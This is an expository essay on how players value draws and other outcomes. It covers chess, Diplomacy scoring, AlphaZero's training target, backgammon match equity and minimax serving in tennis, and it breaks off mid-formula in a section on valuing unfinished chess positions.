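The right-hand side is White's share of the decisive games. If both players have a draw value of 0.6, they both gain by agreeing to a draw whenever White would win between 40% and 60% of the decisive games. That covers many quiet positions. If both have a draw value of 0.5 and agree about the chances, they can't both strictly gain from a draw in any position. Players with that draw value may still agree to one because they are tired, or because each rates her own chances lower than her opponent does.

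Now suppose both players value a draw at 1/3, as they would if they wanted to maximise their expected points in a tournament that gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both would rather decide the game by a coin toss, worth 1.5 points to each on average, than agree a draw, worth 1. This scoring system removes a reason to agree draws, but it gives two players who meet twice a reason to trade wins, because one win each earns them 3 points apiece and two draws earn them 2.

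### Evidence on draws and scoring

The best-known suspicion about agreed draws concerns Soviet grandmasters during the Cold War. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, used games from 1940 to 1978 to test whether Soviet players in international all-play-all tournaments drew with one another on purpose to save effort for their other opponents. They found the results consistent with draw collusion and inconsistent with normal competition among the Soviet players. Soviet players also won all five of the period's Candidates tournaments, which helped decide who would challenge for the world title. In Moul and Nye's simulations of these tournaments, the probability of such a sweep was 60% with collusion and 25% without.

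The sweep alone is weak evidence of collusion, since it was fairly likely if the Soviets colluded and not very surprising if they didn't. Most of the evidence has to come from Moul and Nye's other tests. If Moul and Nye are right, the relevant outcome for these players was something like "a draw, and a rest before the next foreign opponent", which two Soviet players could both value at more than half a win.

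Football offers evidence of how changing the points affects play. English football introduced the 3-1-0 system in 1981/82, and most other leagues followed in the 1990s. A win had previously earned 2 points, so for a team that wanted points, the change cut the value of a draw from 1/2 to 1/3 of a win. *Tournament design* (2024), a research review, cites a 2010 study by Moschini, who built a game-theoretic model in which the value of a win could vary and compared it with league results. The new system led to significantly more goals and a smaller share of draws, as the model predicted.

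The review also cites a 2004 paper by Abrevaya on a reform in North American professional ice hockey. A team that lost in overtime began to keep one point, while the winner still got two, so a game decided in overtime produced three points in total instead of two. For evenly matched teams, reaching overtime was worth up to 1.5 points each, or 0.75 of a win, so the combined value for both teams could reach 1.5 wins. Teams that were level near the end had a joint interest in playing out the clock, and as a side effect of the reform, the share of games that went to overtime rose.

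The evidence from chess is less clear. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, puts the draw rate at up to about 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the top engines. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were draws. But in a collection of tournament games from March 2026, Qi found a noticeably lower draw rate among players rated 2700 or more. Qi attributes this partly to that year's Candidates Tournament and some entrants' preparation for it, because a win there was worth much more than a draw. A low draw value would produce this pattern, but one month's games can't separate the effect of the incentive from the habits of those particular players.

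Draw rates also change when the scoring stays the same. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), about 24% of classical games ended in draws from 2015 to early 2020, and about 28% afterwards. Much stronger neural-network engines became freely available in autumn 2020, and changes in the players' ratings explain little of the increase. The pandemic interrupted play at nearly the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the engines caused the increase. Still, players who prepare with better engines may make fewer losing mistakes. Two people who badly want to win can draw game after game, so a high draw rate doesn't show that they value draws highly.

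Under the present rules, a chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and players who are in trouble or want an easy day can aim for this. Qi proposes that White should lose if White is responsible for the repetition. In simulated games between copies of the engine Stockfish, this rule reduced draws, and in some conditions both sides won more often. A rule that penalised both colours for repetition increased White's advantage, because Black relies on repetition as a defence. Qi's rule would make some draws unavailable without changing what a draw is worth, so two players who both valued a draw at more than a half could still agree to one.

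### The draw value in AlphaZero

A program's designers have to choose a value for draws, even if they do so without much discussion. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, estimated and maximised its probability of winning, which was enough because its designers treated every game of Go as a win or a loss. Extending the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) required a different objective, so AlphaZero estimates and maximises the "expected outcome" (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

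AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. At the end of each game, the training procedure assigned a number $z$, which was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A neural network looked at positions from the game and produced a prediction $v$ for each. Training then adjusted the network to reduce several quantities, one of which was the squared error $(z - v)^2$. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of $z$, so $v$ came to approximate the average result from that position:

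$$v \approx P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

Adding 1 to $v$ and dividing by 2 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, where a draw is worth a half. In *How AlphaZero Wins*, Mackenzie (2017) gives the example of a position with 40% wins, 50% draws and 10% losses. Its expected score is $0.40 + 0.50/2 = 0.65$, which corresponds to $v = 0.30$.

Valuing a draw at a half has the practical advantage of making self-play zero-sum. One side's expected outcome is always the other's with the sign reversed, so a single number serves both players. If both players valued a draw at 1/3, one player's number would no longer determine the other's.

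The disadvantage is that $v$ combines three probabilities, which cannot be recovered from it. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for an average score of 0.64. A program that won 64 games and lost 36 would have the same average. If draws were worth 1/3 instead of 1/2, the first record would average 0.52 and the second would still average 0.64. A designer who wanted AlphaZero to play for this scoring system would have to retrain the network with the new value for draws, or have it predict wins, draws and losses separately, because she could not convert the old values of $v$.

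### What a shared draw is worth

Many rulebooks leave the players' objective unclear, although people sometimes treat games as the special case in which utility is well defined because the point is to win. In Castle Panic, the players win or lose as a group, but after a win one of them becomes the "Master Slayer". The rules don't specify how much better that is than an ordinary win. If a loss is worth 0, an ordinary win $m$ and a win with the title 1, a player should accept a fall in the group's chances from 90% to 80% to secure the title if $0.8 > 0.9m$, or $m$ is below about 0.89. Players at the same table may have different values of $m$.

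Draws are a more serious problem in Diplomacy than in chess. Allan Calhamer designed the game for seven players, each controlling a European great power before the First World War. They negotiate, make non-binding promises, and write their orders in secret. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins alone, which players call a solo. Under Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules*, the players can also agree to end the game, and everyone with pieces on the board will then "share equally in a draw".

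If a shared draw is a shared win, each of the $n$ survivors gets $1/n$ of a win. If a draw is worth half a win, as in chess, and the survivors split that half, each gets $1/(2n)$. A more modest reading is that the rule on shared draws only makes the survivors equal, so that a player with one centre has done as well as one with 17. That reading provides no comparison between a draw and a solo win. In Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players can also stop after a set number of turns or hours, in which case the player with the most centres wins and tied players "share in victory". The different wording suggests that a shared draw is worth less than a shared victory, but not how much less.

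Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* compares two formulas for scoring a draw between $K$ of $N$ players. The first gives each survivor $N/K$ points, so in the ordinary seven-player game a solo win earns 7 points and a two-way draw earns each survivor 3.5. The second gives each survivor $N-K$ points, the number of players eliminated, so a solo win earns 6 and a two-way draw earns each survivor 5.

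These numbers can determine whether a player should betray her allies. Suppose three survivors have a secure draw, and one of them could attack the others, winning alone with probability $p$ and otherwise losing. She should attack if $p$ is greater than the value of a three-way draw. This value is 1/3 if survivors divide a win, 1/6 if they divide half a win, and 2/3 if they score one point for each eliminated player. With a 40% chance of winning alone, she should attack under the first two scoring rules but not the third.

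In his 1974 article *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer thought that either raising or lowering the value of a draw would make the game less competitive. Raising it gives players more reason to aim for a draw from the start, while lowering it gives them less reason to unite against a leader who is about to win. He also defended giving each player in a draw an equal share. He argued that a large power that objects to sharing with a tiny one can refuse the draw and try to eliminate the tiny power first, and that if nobody manages to do so, the tiny power has earned its place.

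Tournament organisers can't leave the question open. Draw-size scoring gives each of $n$ survivors $1/n$ of the points. Sum-of-squares scoring gives a player with $C_i$ centres the share

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

*Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of blog posts, applies several other systems to a game in which England finished with 12 centres, Russia with 9, Turkey with 8 and Italy with 5. The table below adds draw-size scoring, sum-of-squares scoring and a formula from *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*. The formula divides 100 points in proportion to $S^2 + 4S + 16$, where $S$ is the number of centres, but gives only 75 for a solo. Each entry is a fraction of the points that the same system gives for a solo. The entries leave out the few points that some systems give to eliminated players.

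| Scoring system | England (12) | Russia (9) | Turkey (8) | Italy (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| C-Diplo | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Detour 98F | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Weasel Moot 2007 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| $S^2 + 4S + 16$ | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
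| Super Pastis | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.91 |

If England's player wants to maximise expected points, she should give up this draw for a 30% chance of a solo under draw-size scoring, but under Super Pastis she should require a chance of almost 90%. The last column corresponds to $d_W + d_B$ in chess. Under Super Pastis, the four survivors together earn nearly twice as much from this draw as one of them would from a solo, so they have a strong shared interest in ending the game there.

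The systems also rank results differently. Birsan points out in *Tournament Practices* that C-Diplo, which gives a 38-point bonus for finishing first, ranks a player who leads one game with 7 centres above a player who finishes second in another with 16. Under draw-size scoring, a player with one centre in a three-way draw scores higher than a player with 16 centres in a seven-way draw.

Under draw-size scoring, players eliminate weak neighbours just to make the draw smaller, which is called draw-whittling, and few of them take risks for a solo. *Tournament Scoring* reports the common complaint that this makes games boring. Sum-of-squares scoring separates the players better, but *Tournament Scoring* acknowledges that it exaggerates small gaps. In the game above, Russia has one more centre than Turkey and gets about a quarter more points. An article in Diplomacy World objects to any system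 in which a draw and a solo distribute the same total, because the object of the game is to win and drawing is secondary. One such system gives 60 points for a solo, 30 each for a two-way draw and 20 each for a three-way draw.

In a tier system, anyone who wins a solo moves to a higher tier, and no number of good draws can make up the difference. A player who ranked gambles the same way would give up a certain first place in a draw for even a one-in-a-million chance of a solo. Her preferences would violate the continuity axiom, so no VNM utility function could represent them.

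Researchers who build Diplomacy programs face the same choice, and they commonly use sum-of-squares, as in *DipLLM* (2025). In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict all seven players' sum-of-squares shares, with a final step that makes the predictions add up to 1. They entered their program, SearchBot, anonymously in 116 online games without negotiation. It averaged 26.6% of the available score, against a human average of 14.3%. It won 16 games alone and drew 43, so solo wins account for about 14 percentage points of its average and draws for almost all of the other 13. The human hosts chose each game's scoring system, so the average combines games in which draws were worth different amounts. If draws had been worth half as much, SearchBot would have scored about 20%, though the human average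 would have fallen too.

### Players who can't win

Even a complete list of draw values may not determine what a player will do. In a game with three or more players, a player who cannot win may still be able to choose who does, which gamers call kingmaking. *Player preferences in N-player games* (Edixhoven and Kosters, 2018) studies kingmaking in a three-player version of Clobber, where a player moves by capturing an adjacent enemy token and the last player to move wins.

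Suppose only two separate pairs of tokens remain. Players 1 and 2 each have a token in one pair, players 2 and 3 each have a token in the other, and it is player 2's turn. If she captures player 1's token, player 3 captures her other token and wins. If she captures player 3's token, player 1 captures her other token and wins. She loses either way, so with a win worth 1 and a loss 0, both moves have an expected utility of 0. Her utility function ranks the moves equally, but her choice determines whether player 1 or player 3 wins.

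Edixhoven and Kosters try to predict such choices from weak assumptions about preferences. Their "selfish" player prefers a certain win to a possible win and a possible win to a certain loss. Their "prudent" player also avoids options that could lead to something worse. These assumptions simplify the game tree considerably, but even the prudent player can't rank one rival's win against another's. Edixhoven and Kosters call the two options incomparable, while a VNM utility function that distinguishes only wins from losses makes her indifferent. In both cases, her choice has to depend on something else, such as a grudge, a promise or a coin toss.

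This is also a problem for her opponents. Players 1 and 3 have clear objectives, but they can't calculate their chances of winning from the rules and everyone's utilities. They have to guess whom player 2 likes better. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) mentions the same difficulty in wargames with more than two sides, where negotiation can become vital.

Diplomacy players have argued for decades about what a losing player should aim for. Calhamer described two schools, "Win Only", which recognises a draw as the only second-best objective, and "Strong Second", which also gives credit for finishing second to a winner. He illustrated the dispute with a postal game in which three players had 17, 11 and 6 centres, and the leader needed one more to win. The second player could have guaranteed himself second place by giving the leader a centre, but he cared only about wins and draws. The third player would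 have been glad to finish second, but he couldn't attack the second player without letting the leader win at once. The two therefore worked together and eventually got a three-way draw.

With different utilities, the game might have ended immediately. Suppose a three-way draw is worth 1/3, second place is worth $s$, and the two weaker players have a 60% chance of holding out. Fighting on is then worth 0.2 to the second player if failure leaves him with nothing, so he should hand over the centre if $s$ is more than 0.2. Arkenstone Publishing concludes that rewarding second place breaks the game. The leader can promise second place to his most dangerous enemy, and he will keep the promise because he loses nothing by doing so.

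### Several players with utility functions

*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an online essay, uses cases in which several agents interact to argue more generally that being an agent doesn't consist in maximising expected utility, except in special cases such as a world with only one agent. Its main example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of, say, $10, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The first player's best offer is the lowest amount the second will accept, whether that is $4 or $6. Both divisions are equilibria, and so are many others. People use ideas of fairness to choose among them, so the essay concludes that their values are part of how they decide and can't all be in the utility function that defines the game.

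Critics replied that a player's utility function can include fairness if the player cares about it. They also argued that the difficulty arises because each player's strategy depends on the other's, and that the players' ability to predict each other matters as well as their values. The essay's defender answered that a calculation that never yields an action is a poor standard of rationality, since people do act.

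A list of the players' utility functions often doesn't determine what happens, because, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had already argued, a player among other reasoning players doesn't face an ordinary maximum problem. The players can still have utility functions. In the Ultimatum Game, the first player lacks a reliable belief about which offers the second will accept. Once he has one, he can use his utility function to choose an offer. The kingmaker in Clobber, by contrast, knows exactly what each move will lead to and still has no reason to prefer one. Adding "I'd rather player 1 won" to her utilities solves her problem completely, whereas adding fairness to the utilities in the Ultimatum Game may only produce another game with several equilibria.

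Two-player zero-sum games avoid the difficulty about beliefs. Even if each player has several minimax strategies, it doesn't matter which they pick, because every combination gives the value of the game and neither player can gain by changing alone. In the Ultimatum Game, by contrast, if the first player expects the $4 equilibrium and the second expects the $6 one, both get nothing.

Chess has this protection only if the two players' draw values add to 1. If both players value a draw at 0.6, they may reach a position where both would gain from a draw but play on because each expects the other to refuse an offer.

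With a third player, a fixed total score is not enough to predict the outcome. Suppose three equally strong Diplomacy players remain under draw-size scoring, and any two of them can eliminate the third and share a two-way draw, which gives them 1/2 each instead of 1/3. The three scores always add to 1, but the players' utility functions don't determine which of the three possible pairs will form.

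The same gap affected the design of SearchBot. Gray and colleagues used regret matching, a procedure that repeatedly simulates a turn and shifts towards the moves that would have done better in earlier simulations. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the simulated strategies approaches an equilibrium. With seven players, the procedure guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player would have done better on average by committing to a single move in advance. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a variant with only France and Austria, which keeps the enormous number of possible orders but gives each player a single opponent. For the full game, Gray and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people in 46,148 online games. SearchBot then chose its moves by assuming that everyone would play like that network after the current turn. Its predictions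 about opponents therefore came from records of human play and not from anyone's utility function. It ranked 17th of 901 players on the site.

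## Matches of several games in chess, backgammon and tennis

If a chess player wants only to win her match, her utility for each result of a single game depends on how much that result changes her chance of winning the match. A draw that wins her the match is worth as much to her as a win, but if she is a point behind with one game left, a draw is worth no more than a loss.

She can calculate these utilities by backward induction (also called dynamic programming). She starts from the final scores and works backwards, calculating her best chance of winning the match at each earlier score.

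### A weaker player's chess match

In a standard example from Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, a player chooses between bold and timid play before each game of a two-game match. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) also shows the problem as a diagram. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* solves it for a player whose bold play wins 45% of games and loses 55%, and whose timid play never wins but draws 90% and loses 10%. A win scores one point and a draw half a point. If the match is tied after two games, the next player to win a game wins the match.

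Both styles average 0.45 points a game, so a player who wanted as many points as possible would have no reason to prefer either.

In sudden death, timid play can't win and might lose, so she should play boldly. This gives her a 45% chance of winning a tied match. The table shows her chance of winning the match from each possible score after one game.

| Score after game 1 | If she plays boldly | If she plays timidly | Better style |
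|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, 1–0 | 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.6975 | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.945 | Timid |
| Level, ½–½ | 0.45 | 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405 | Bold |
| Behind, 0–1 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 | 0 | Bold |

In the first game, bold play leads to a 1–0 score with probability 0.45 and to 0–1 with probability 0.55, while timid play leads to ½–½ or 0–1. Using the best value in each row, her chances are

$$\text{bold: } 0.45(0.945) + 0.55(0.2025) = 0.5366,$$
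$$\text{timid: } 0.90(0.45) + 0.10(0.2025) = 0.4253.$$

So she should start boldly and then play timidly only if she is ahead. She wins the match about 53.7% of the time, although she is the weaker player in every game.

If she always plays boldly, she wins both games with probability 0.2025 and ties with probability 0.495, so her chance of winning the match is $0.2025 + 0.495 \times 0.45$, or about 42.5%. Planning one bold game and one timid game in advance, in either order, gives exactly the same chance, and planning two timid games gives about 36%. The extra 11 percentage points come entirely from looking at the score before choosing how to play.

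The best policy does not raise her average score, which is 0.9 points over the two games whatever she does. Under this policy she wins 1½–½ in 40.5% of matches, loses 0–2 in 30.25%, and ties the rest, so her wins are narrow and her losses are heavy. Winning 2–0 counts the same as winning 1½–½, so the points she gives up would have been useless to her.

Her draw value also changes with the score. If $V_W$, $V_D$ and $V_L$ are her chances of winning the match after winning, drawing and losing the current game, then

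$$d = \frac{V_D - V_L}{V_W - V_L}.$$

On a scale where a loss is worth 0 and a win 1, let $d$ be the value of a draw. In the first game, $d$ is $(0.45 - 0.2025)/(0.945 - 0.2025)$, or exactly 1/3. In the second game, it is 1 if the player is ahead, 0.45 if she is level and 0 if she is behind. Timid play is worth $0.9d$ and bold play 0.45, so timid play is better only when $d$ is above a half. Her attitude to the match does not change after she wins the first game, though a spectator might think she has become cautious.

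Her opponent's chance of winning the match is always one minus hers, so if he also cares only about the match, his draw value is $1-d$ and each game is zero-sum.

### How far switching styles can help

The result does not depend on the tie-break. In *Can a Weaker Player Win?*, Anselmi and Gaujal (2026) study matches that can end in a tie, which they count as halfway between a win and a loss. In their opening example, the defensive style wins 10% of games, draws 75% and loses 15%, while the offensive style again wins 45% and loses 55%. Over two games, a player who attacks first, then defends after a win or attacks again after a loss, wins 38.25% of matches and loses 30.25%.

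Anselmi and Gaujal prove that switching can't give a weak player an advantage in a match of any length if her defence loses at least as often as her attack wins. If her defence wins exactly as often as it loses, she is guaranteed to do at least as well as her opponent. With such a defence, she does better in every match of two or more games if her attack wins more often than her defence does.

The length of the match also matters. Suppose she attacks until she is ahead and then defends, a policy Anselmi and Gaujal call *catenaccio*. If her defence always draws and her attack wins 45% of games and loses 55%, she will eventually lead with probability 0.45/0.55, about 82%, and can then draw every remaining game. But if both styles lose on average and her defence sometimes loses, her chance of losing the match approaches certainty as the number of games grows. In one of their examples, where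 both styles lose only slightly more often than they win, the best length for the weaker player is 32 games.

Average points per game are therefore a poor guide to utility in a short match but matter more in a long one. A reader commenting on Cut the Knot's page notes that the strategy works only because the opponent can't choose to play for a draw. If he could also adapt, she would no longer know the probabilities of each style's results, and both players would need to solve for minimax strategies at every score.

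### Doubling in backgammon

Backgammon is a race in which two players move their pieces according to dice. The players record the stake on a doubling cube. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. Her opponent can either drop, losing the game and the current stake, or take, and play on for twice the stake. The player who takes gains the sole right to offer the next double.

Suppose that two people are playing for money with a stake of 1, and one of them doubles. The other loses 1 if he drops. If he takes, he wins 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 2, so he should take if

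$$2p - 2(1-p) \ge -1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \ge \tfrac14.$$

This 25% threshold ignores later doubles and gammons (wins that count double because the loser has not removed any pieces from the board). It also assumes that a player's utility increases linearly with money.

In a match, the players collect points until one of them reaches a target, and points beyond the target are worthless. *Match Play*, a guide on the website Backgammon Galore, explains how to use match equity tables, which list a player's chance of winning the match from each score. The best-known table is Woolsey-Heinrich, which Kit Woolsey created from Hal Heinrich's records of actual matches and published in 1992.

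Suppose you need 3 more points to win the match and your opponent needs 4. He doubles. If you drop, he gains a point, the score is level and your chance is 50%. If you take and lose, he gains 2 points and your chance is 40%. If you take and win, you gain 2 points and your chance is 83%. You should take if

$$0.83p + 0.40(1-p) \ge 0.50, \quad\text{so}\quad p \ge \frac{0.10}{0.43} \approx 23\%.$$

More generally, let $D$ be your chance of winning the match after dropping, $L$ after taking and losing, and $W$ after taking and winning. The threshold for taking is $(D-L)/(W-L)$. This is the draw-value formula, because dropping, like a draw, is a certain result between a win and a loss in the doubled game. The following table applies it to several scores.

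| Situation of the player deciding | Drop | Take and lose | Take and win | Chance needed to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players need 15 points | 46% | 42% | 58% | 25% |
| Needs 3, opponent needs 4 | 50% | 40% | 83% | 23% |
| Same score, but half the opponent's wins are gammons | 50% | 20% | 83% | 48% |
| Needs 4, opponent needs 2, and will redouble at once | 17% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Needs 1, opponent needs 3, late in the match | 51% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
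| Leads 12–4 in a match to 15, doubled from 4 to 8 | 79% | 50% | 100% | 58% |

Losing a gammon in a doubled game gives the opponent 4 points, which is enough to win the match in the third row. In the fourth row, the trailing player would already lose the match by losing the doubled game, so she risks nothing more by redoubling to 4, and she would win the match if she won the redoubled game.

The 2% threshold applies after the Crawford game, the one game played without doubling when a player first comes within a point of winning. After that game, the trailing player has nothing to lose by doubling straight away. If the leader drops here, her opponent needs 2 more points, and if she takes and loses, he needs 1. A single game will usually decide the match either way, so she is almost as well off taking and losing as dropping. *Match Play* describes a leader with only a 10% chance of winning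 the current game. Her chance of winning the match is 55% if she takes and 51% if she drops, though many people would drop.

The 58% threshold comes from the book chapter *Match Play* by Robertie, a two-time winner of the Monte Carlo world championship. The leader needs only 3 of the 8 points at stake, while her opponent can use all 8 to draw level, so she should decline the double even if she is a slight favourite in the game.

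In Robertie's most striking example, a player leads 10–0 in a match to 15 and has a 78% chance of winning a game in which the stake is already 4. In a money game, he should redouble to maximise his expected winnings, and his opponent should concede. In the match, the opponent would accept and immediately redouble to 16, leaving the leader with a 78% chance of winning the match. If the leader never redoubles, he wins the match more than 95% of the time.

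The money threshold is still a good approximation in many games. When both players need 15 points, each point adds about 4 percentage points to a player's chance of winning, so match utility is almost linear in points and the threshold is 25%. Robertie found that only the last three games of a 35-game match in 1981 contained doubling decisions that depended on the score. He also concluded that a player who should take an initial double in a money game should generally take it in a match. Most exceptions involve higher stakes and scores close to the target.

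The probabilities in the tables also depend on who is playing. Robert-Jan Veldhuizen compiled a table in 2004 by having the program GNU Backgammon play itself. His table gives a threshold of about 24% for the worked example, almost the same as the Woolsey-Heinrich table. All these tables assume equal opponents, so they give each player a 50% chance at a level score. A much stronger player could expect more than 50% after dropping, and so would have more reason to wait for another game.

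Backgammon players can also be bold or timid in their choice of moves. Robertie advises a leader to steer towards a straight race, where sudden reversals are rare, and a trailing player to look for complications. He limits this advice to choices between moves of roughly equal strength. He thinks leaders often become too cautious and drop doubles they should take. A trailing player can exploit this by doubling when the leader is likely to make that mistake, so a doubling decision can depend on the opponent's habits as well as the score.

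### When winning each point is enough

Under the usual model of tennis, a player should play every point simply to win it, and can apparently ignore the match arithmetic. This holds even though some points matter far more than others. Points make up games, games make up sets, and sets make up the match, so a player can win the match with fewer points than her opponent.

Walker, Wooders and Amir (2011), in *Equilibrium play in matches*, proved this for what they call binary Markov games. In such a match, one player wins each point and the other loses it, and the score then moves to one of two new scores. How the players' choices affect the current point may depend on the score, since a different player may be serving, but not on how the players reached that score. The theorem also requires a monotonicity condition. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*,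 explain that this means winning the current point is always better than losing it.

The theorem has three parts:

- If both players play an equilibrium of each point, they are also playing an equilibrium of the match.
- A player who uses a minimax strategy in each point is using a minimax strategy in the match.
- If each point has only one equilibrium, the match has only one equilibrium too, and both players use minimax at every point.

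A tennis point has only two results, so the reasoning for a game with two outcomes applies. If a player's chance of winning the match is $V_W$ after winning the current point and $V_L$ after losing it, these are her utilities for the two results, so when $V_W$ is greater than $V_L$ she should maximise her chance of winning the point. The difference $V_W - V_L$ measures the point's importance. It multiplies everything she can gain or lose on the point by the same positive number, which changes the stakes but not the best strategy. A server should therefore mix her serves in the same proportions at 40–0 as on match point, if she is serving from the same side of the court.

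The monotonicity condition rules out scoring systems that sometimes reward losing. Ordinary tennis scoring does not do this, but a rule that gave the loser of the opening point a three-point bonus would make both players want to lose that point.

In Bertsekas's chess match, losing a game does not help a player either, but each game has three possible results, so maximising the chance of a win is not always best. A player can raise her chance of winning a game by giving up some chance of a draw, and whether this helps depends on $V_D$ as well as $V_W$ and $V_L$. If games could not be drawn, the weaker player would do best to always choose the style more likely to win the game, and she would still be the underdog. Similarly, the theorem does not cover backgammon matches, because a game can be worth one, two or many more points.

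*The value of a draw in quasi-binary matches* (Lasso de la Vega and Volij, 2016) extends the result to matches in which a draw leaves the score unchanged and the players repeat the game. A draw is then worth the player's chance of eventually winning that game, which equals her share of the decisive games. In the paper's simplified chess example, a draw is worth 2/3 to White and 1/3 to Black. This value depends only on the game being repeated, not on the match score. Players who value draws this way and use minimax in each game play an equilibrium of the match.

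A match to six wins comes closer to this model than a match with a fixed number of games, since a draw doesn't use up one of the games. The 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov had this format. The organisers stopped it after five months and 48 games, with Karpov leading 5–3 and 40 games drawn. But chess players normally swap colours after a draw, so they don't repeat quite the same game. In Bertsekas's match, a draw also leaves one fewer game to play, so the draw value can change from one game to the next.

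### Testing the theory on tennis serves

Walker and Wooders treat each serve as a simple game in which the server chooses left or right and the receiver guesses which way it will go. They illustrate it with these hypothetical chances that the server wins the point:

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points whichever way he serves. If the receiver guesses left only half the time, serving left wins 68.5% and serving right wins 61%, so the server should serve left more often. As in O'Neill's card game, both choices succeed equally often in equilibrium, and a researcher can check this without observing what the receiver guessed.

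Walker and Wooders studied about 3,000 first serves from ten matches between top male players. Each match contained four kinds of point, because either player could be serving from either side of the court, so there were 40 tests. They rejected equal win rates for the two serve directions at the 5% level in one test, while chance alone would produce about two rejections. The joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.852. But the players switched serve direction too often to be choosing at random.

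This was encouraging for the theory, but a test based on ten matches can't reliably detect small mistakes. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver in their example had guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, their joint test would have detected the difference only 58% of the time.

In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. Men's win rates were very close to equal. Their test had a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in only one run for men's first serves, but in about 45% of runs for women's. When they divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, win rates were consistent with equilibrium against higher-ranked receivers but not against lower-ranked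 ones.

Gauriot and colleagues suggest that this difference between men and women could reflect incentives or selection. Serves are faster in men's tennis, and servers win 64% of points, compared with 58% in women's tennis, so guessing badly may hurt a man more. Both men and women still had patterns in their serves, but these were weaker among higher-ranked men than lower-ranked men.

Equal average win rates do not show that players ignore the score. A server could use his favourite serve mainly on important points and another serve on the rest, and the two serves' average win rates over the whole match might still look equal. Equal averages also do not show that points are independent, which the theorem assumes.

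Anderson and colleagues allow the last two first-serve directions to affect the next serve. A player may serve better to a spot he has just used, for example, or the receiver may return such a serve better. They also include serves aimed at the receiver's body and calculate the server's chance of winning the whole service game, the run of points he serves. On this model, most elite players, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, had unequal chances of winning with different serves.

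Some estimated gains from better serving are very large. Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic, and Anderson and colleagues calculate that he would have won 91.5% with the best strategy. A small improvement on each point can have a larger effect on the game because a player has to win several points to win it. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, his chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62.3%.

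But the 91.5% figure holds only if Djokovic doesn't adapt. The best strategy is completely predictable once he knows it, and Anderson and colleagues don't advise professionals to use it. They had only about 100 to 200 service games for a typical pair of players, so they had to estimate many probabilities from limited data. They found that less predictable strategies, designed to allow for errors in these estimates, would also have increased the servers' chances of winning.

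Their analysis also separates what the players want from what they believe. In the model that usually fitted best, servers try to win the current point, allowing for a possible second serve, but don't plan for the rest of the service game. Planning further ahead would have added almost nothing. Most of the loss came from mistaken beliefs about which serves were likely to succeed. So the players seem to have had roughly the right objective, even if they often chose badly.

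*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) tests whether the score affects how tennis players serve. It examines ten of the best servers in men's tennis between 2010 and 2015 and separates ordinary points from pressure points, such as break points, on which the server can lose the service game. The pooled data looked consistent with minimax, as in Walker and Wooders's study. Separating the points showed that some serves were more successful than others and that the players used their best serves more often under pressure.

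John McEnroe's serves to Björn Borg in the 1980 Wimbledon final show how an average can hide changes with the score. From the left side of the court, McEnroe served to Borg's stronger forehand about half the time overall, but only 20% of the time at 30–40, when losing the point would have lost him the game. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand before McEnroe served.

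Changing serves under pressure contradicts the theorem's prediction, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. *Minimax Under Pressure* points out that a serve may become less effective as the receiver sees more of it. Using the best serve at 40–0 would then make it weaker on a later break point, so a server trying to win the match might rightly save it. Two ways of winning the same point can then leave him with different chances of winning the match, so "won the point" doesn't describe the outcome in enough detail.

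## The worth of an unfinished chess game

The weaker player in Bertsekas's chess match can work backwards from the final scores because a two-game match has so few of them. In principle, she could do the same within a single game. But her utilities are defined only for finished games, and she may have to choose a move when the end is fifty moves away. She needs a way to value the current position based on the outcomes it could lead to.

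### Working backwards from the end

Let $v(x)$ be the perfect-play value of position $x$ for White, with a win at 1, a draw at ½ and a loss at 0. In a finished game, $v$ is just the result. In any other position,

$$v(x) = \begin{cases}\max_y v(y) & \text{if White is to move,}\\ \min_y v(y) & \text{if Black is to move,}\end{cases}$$

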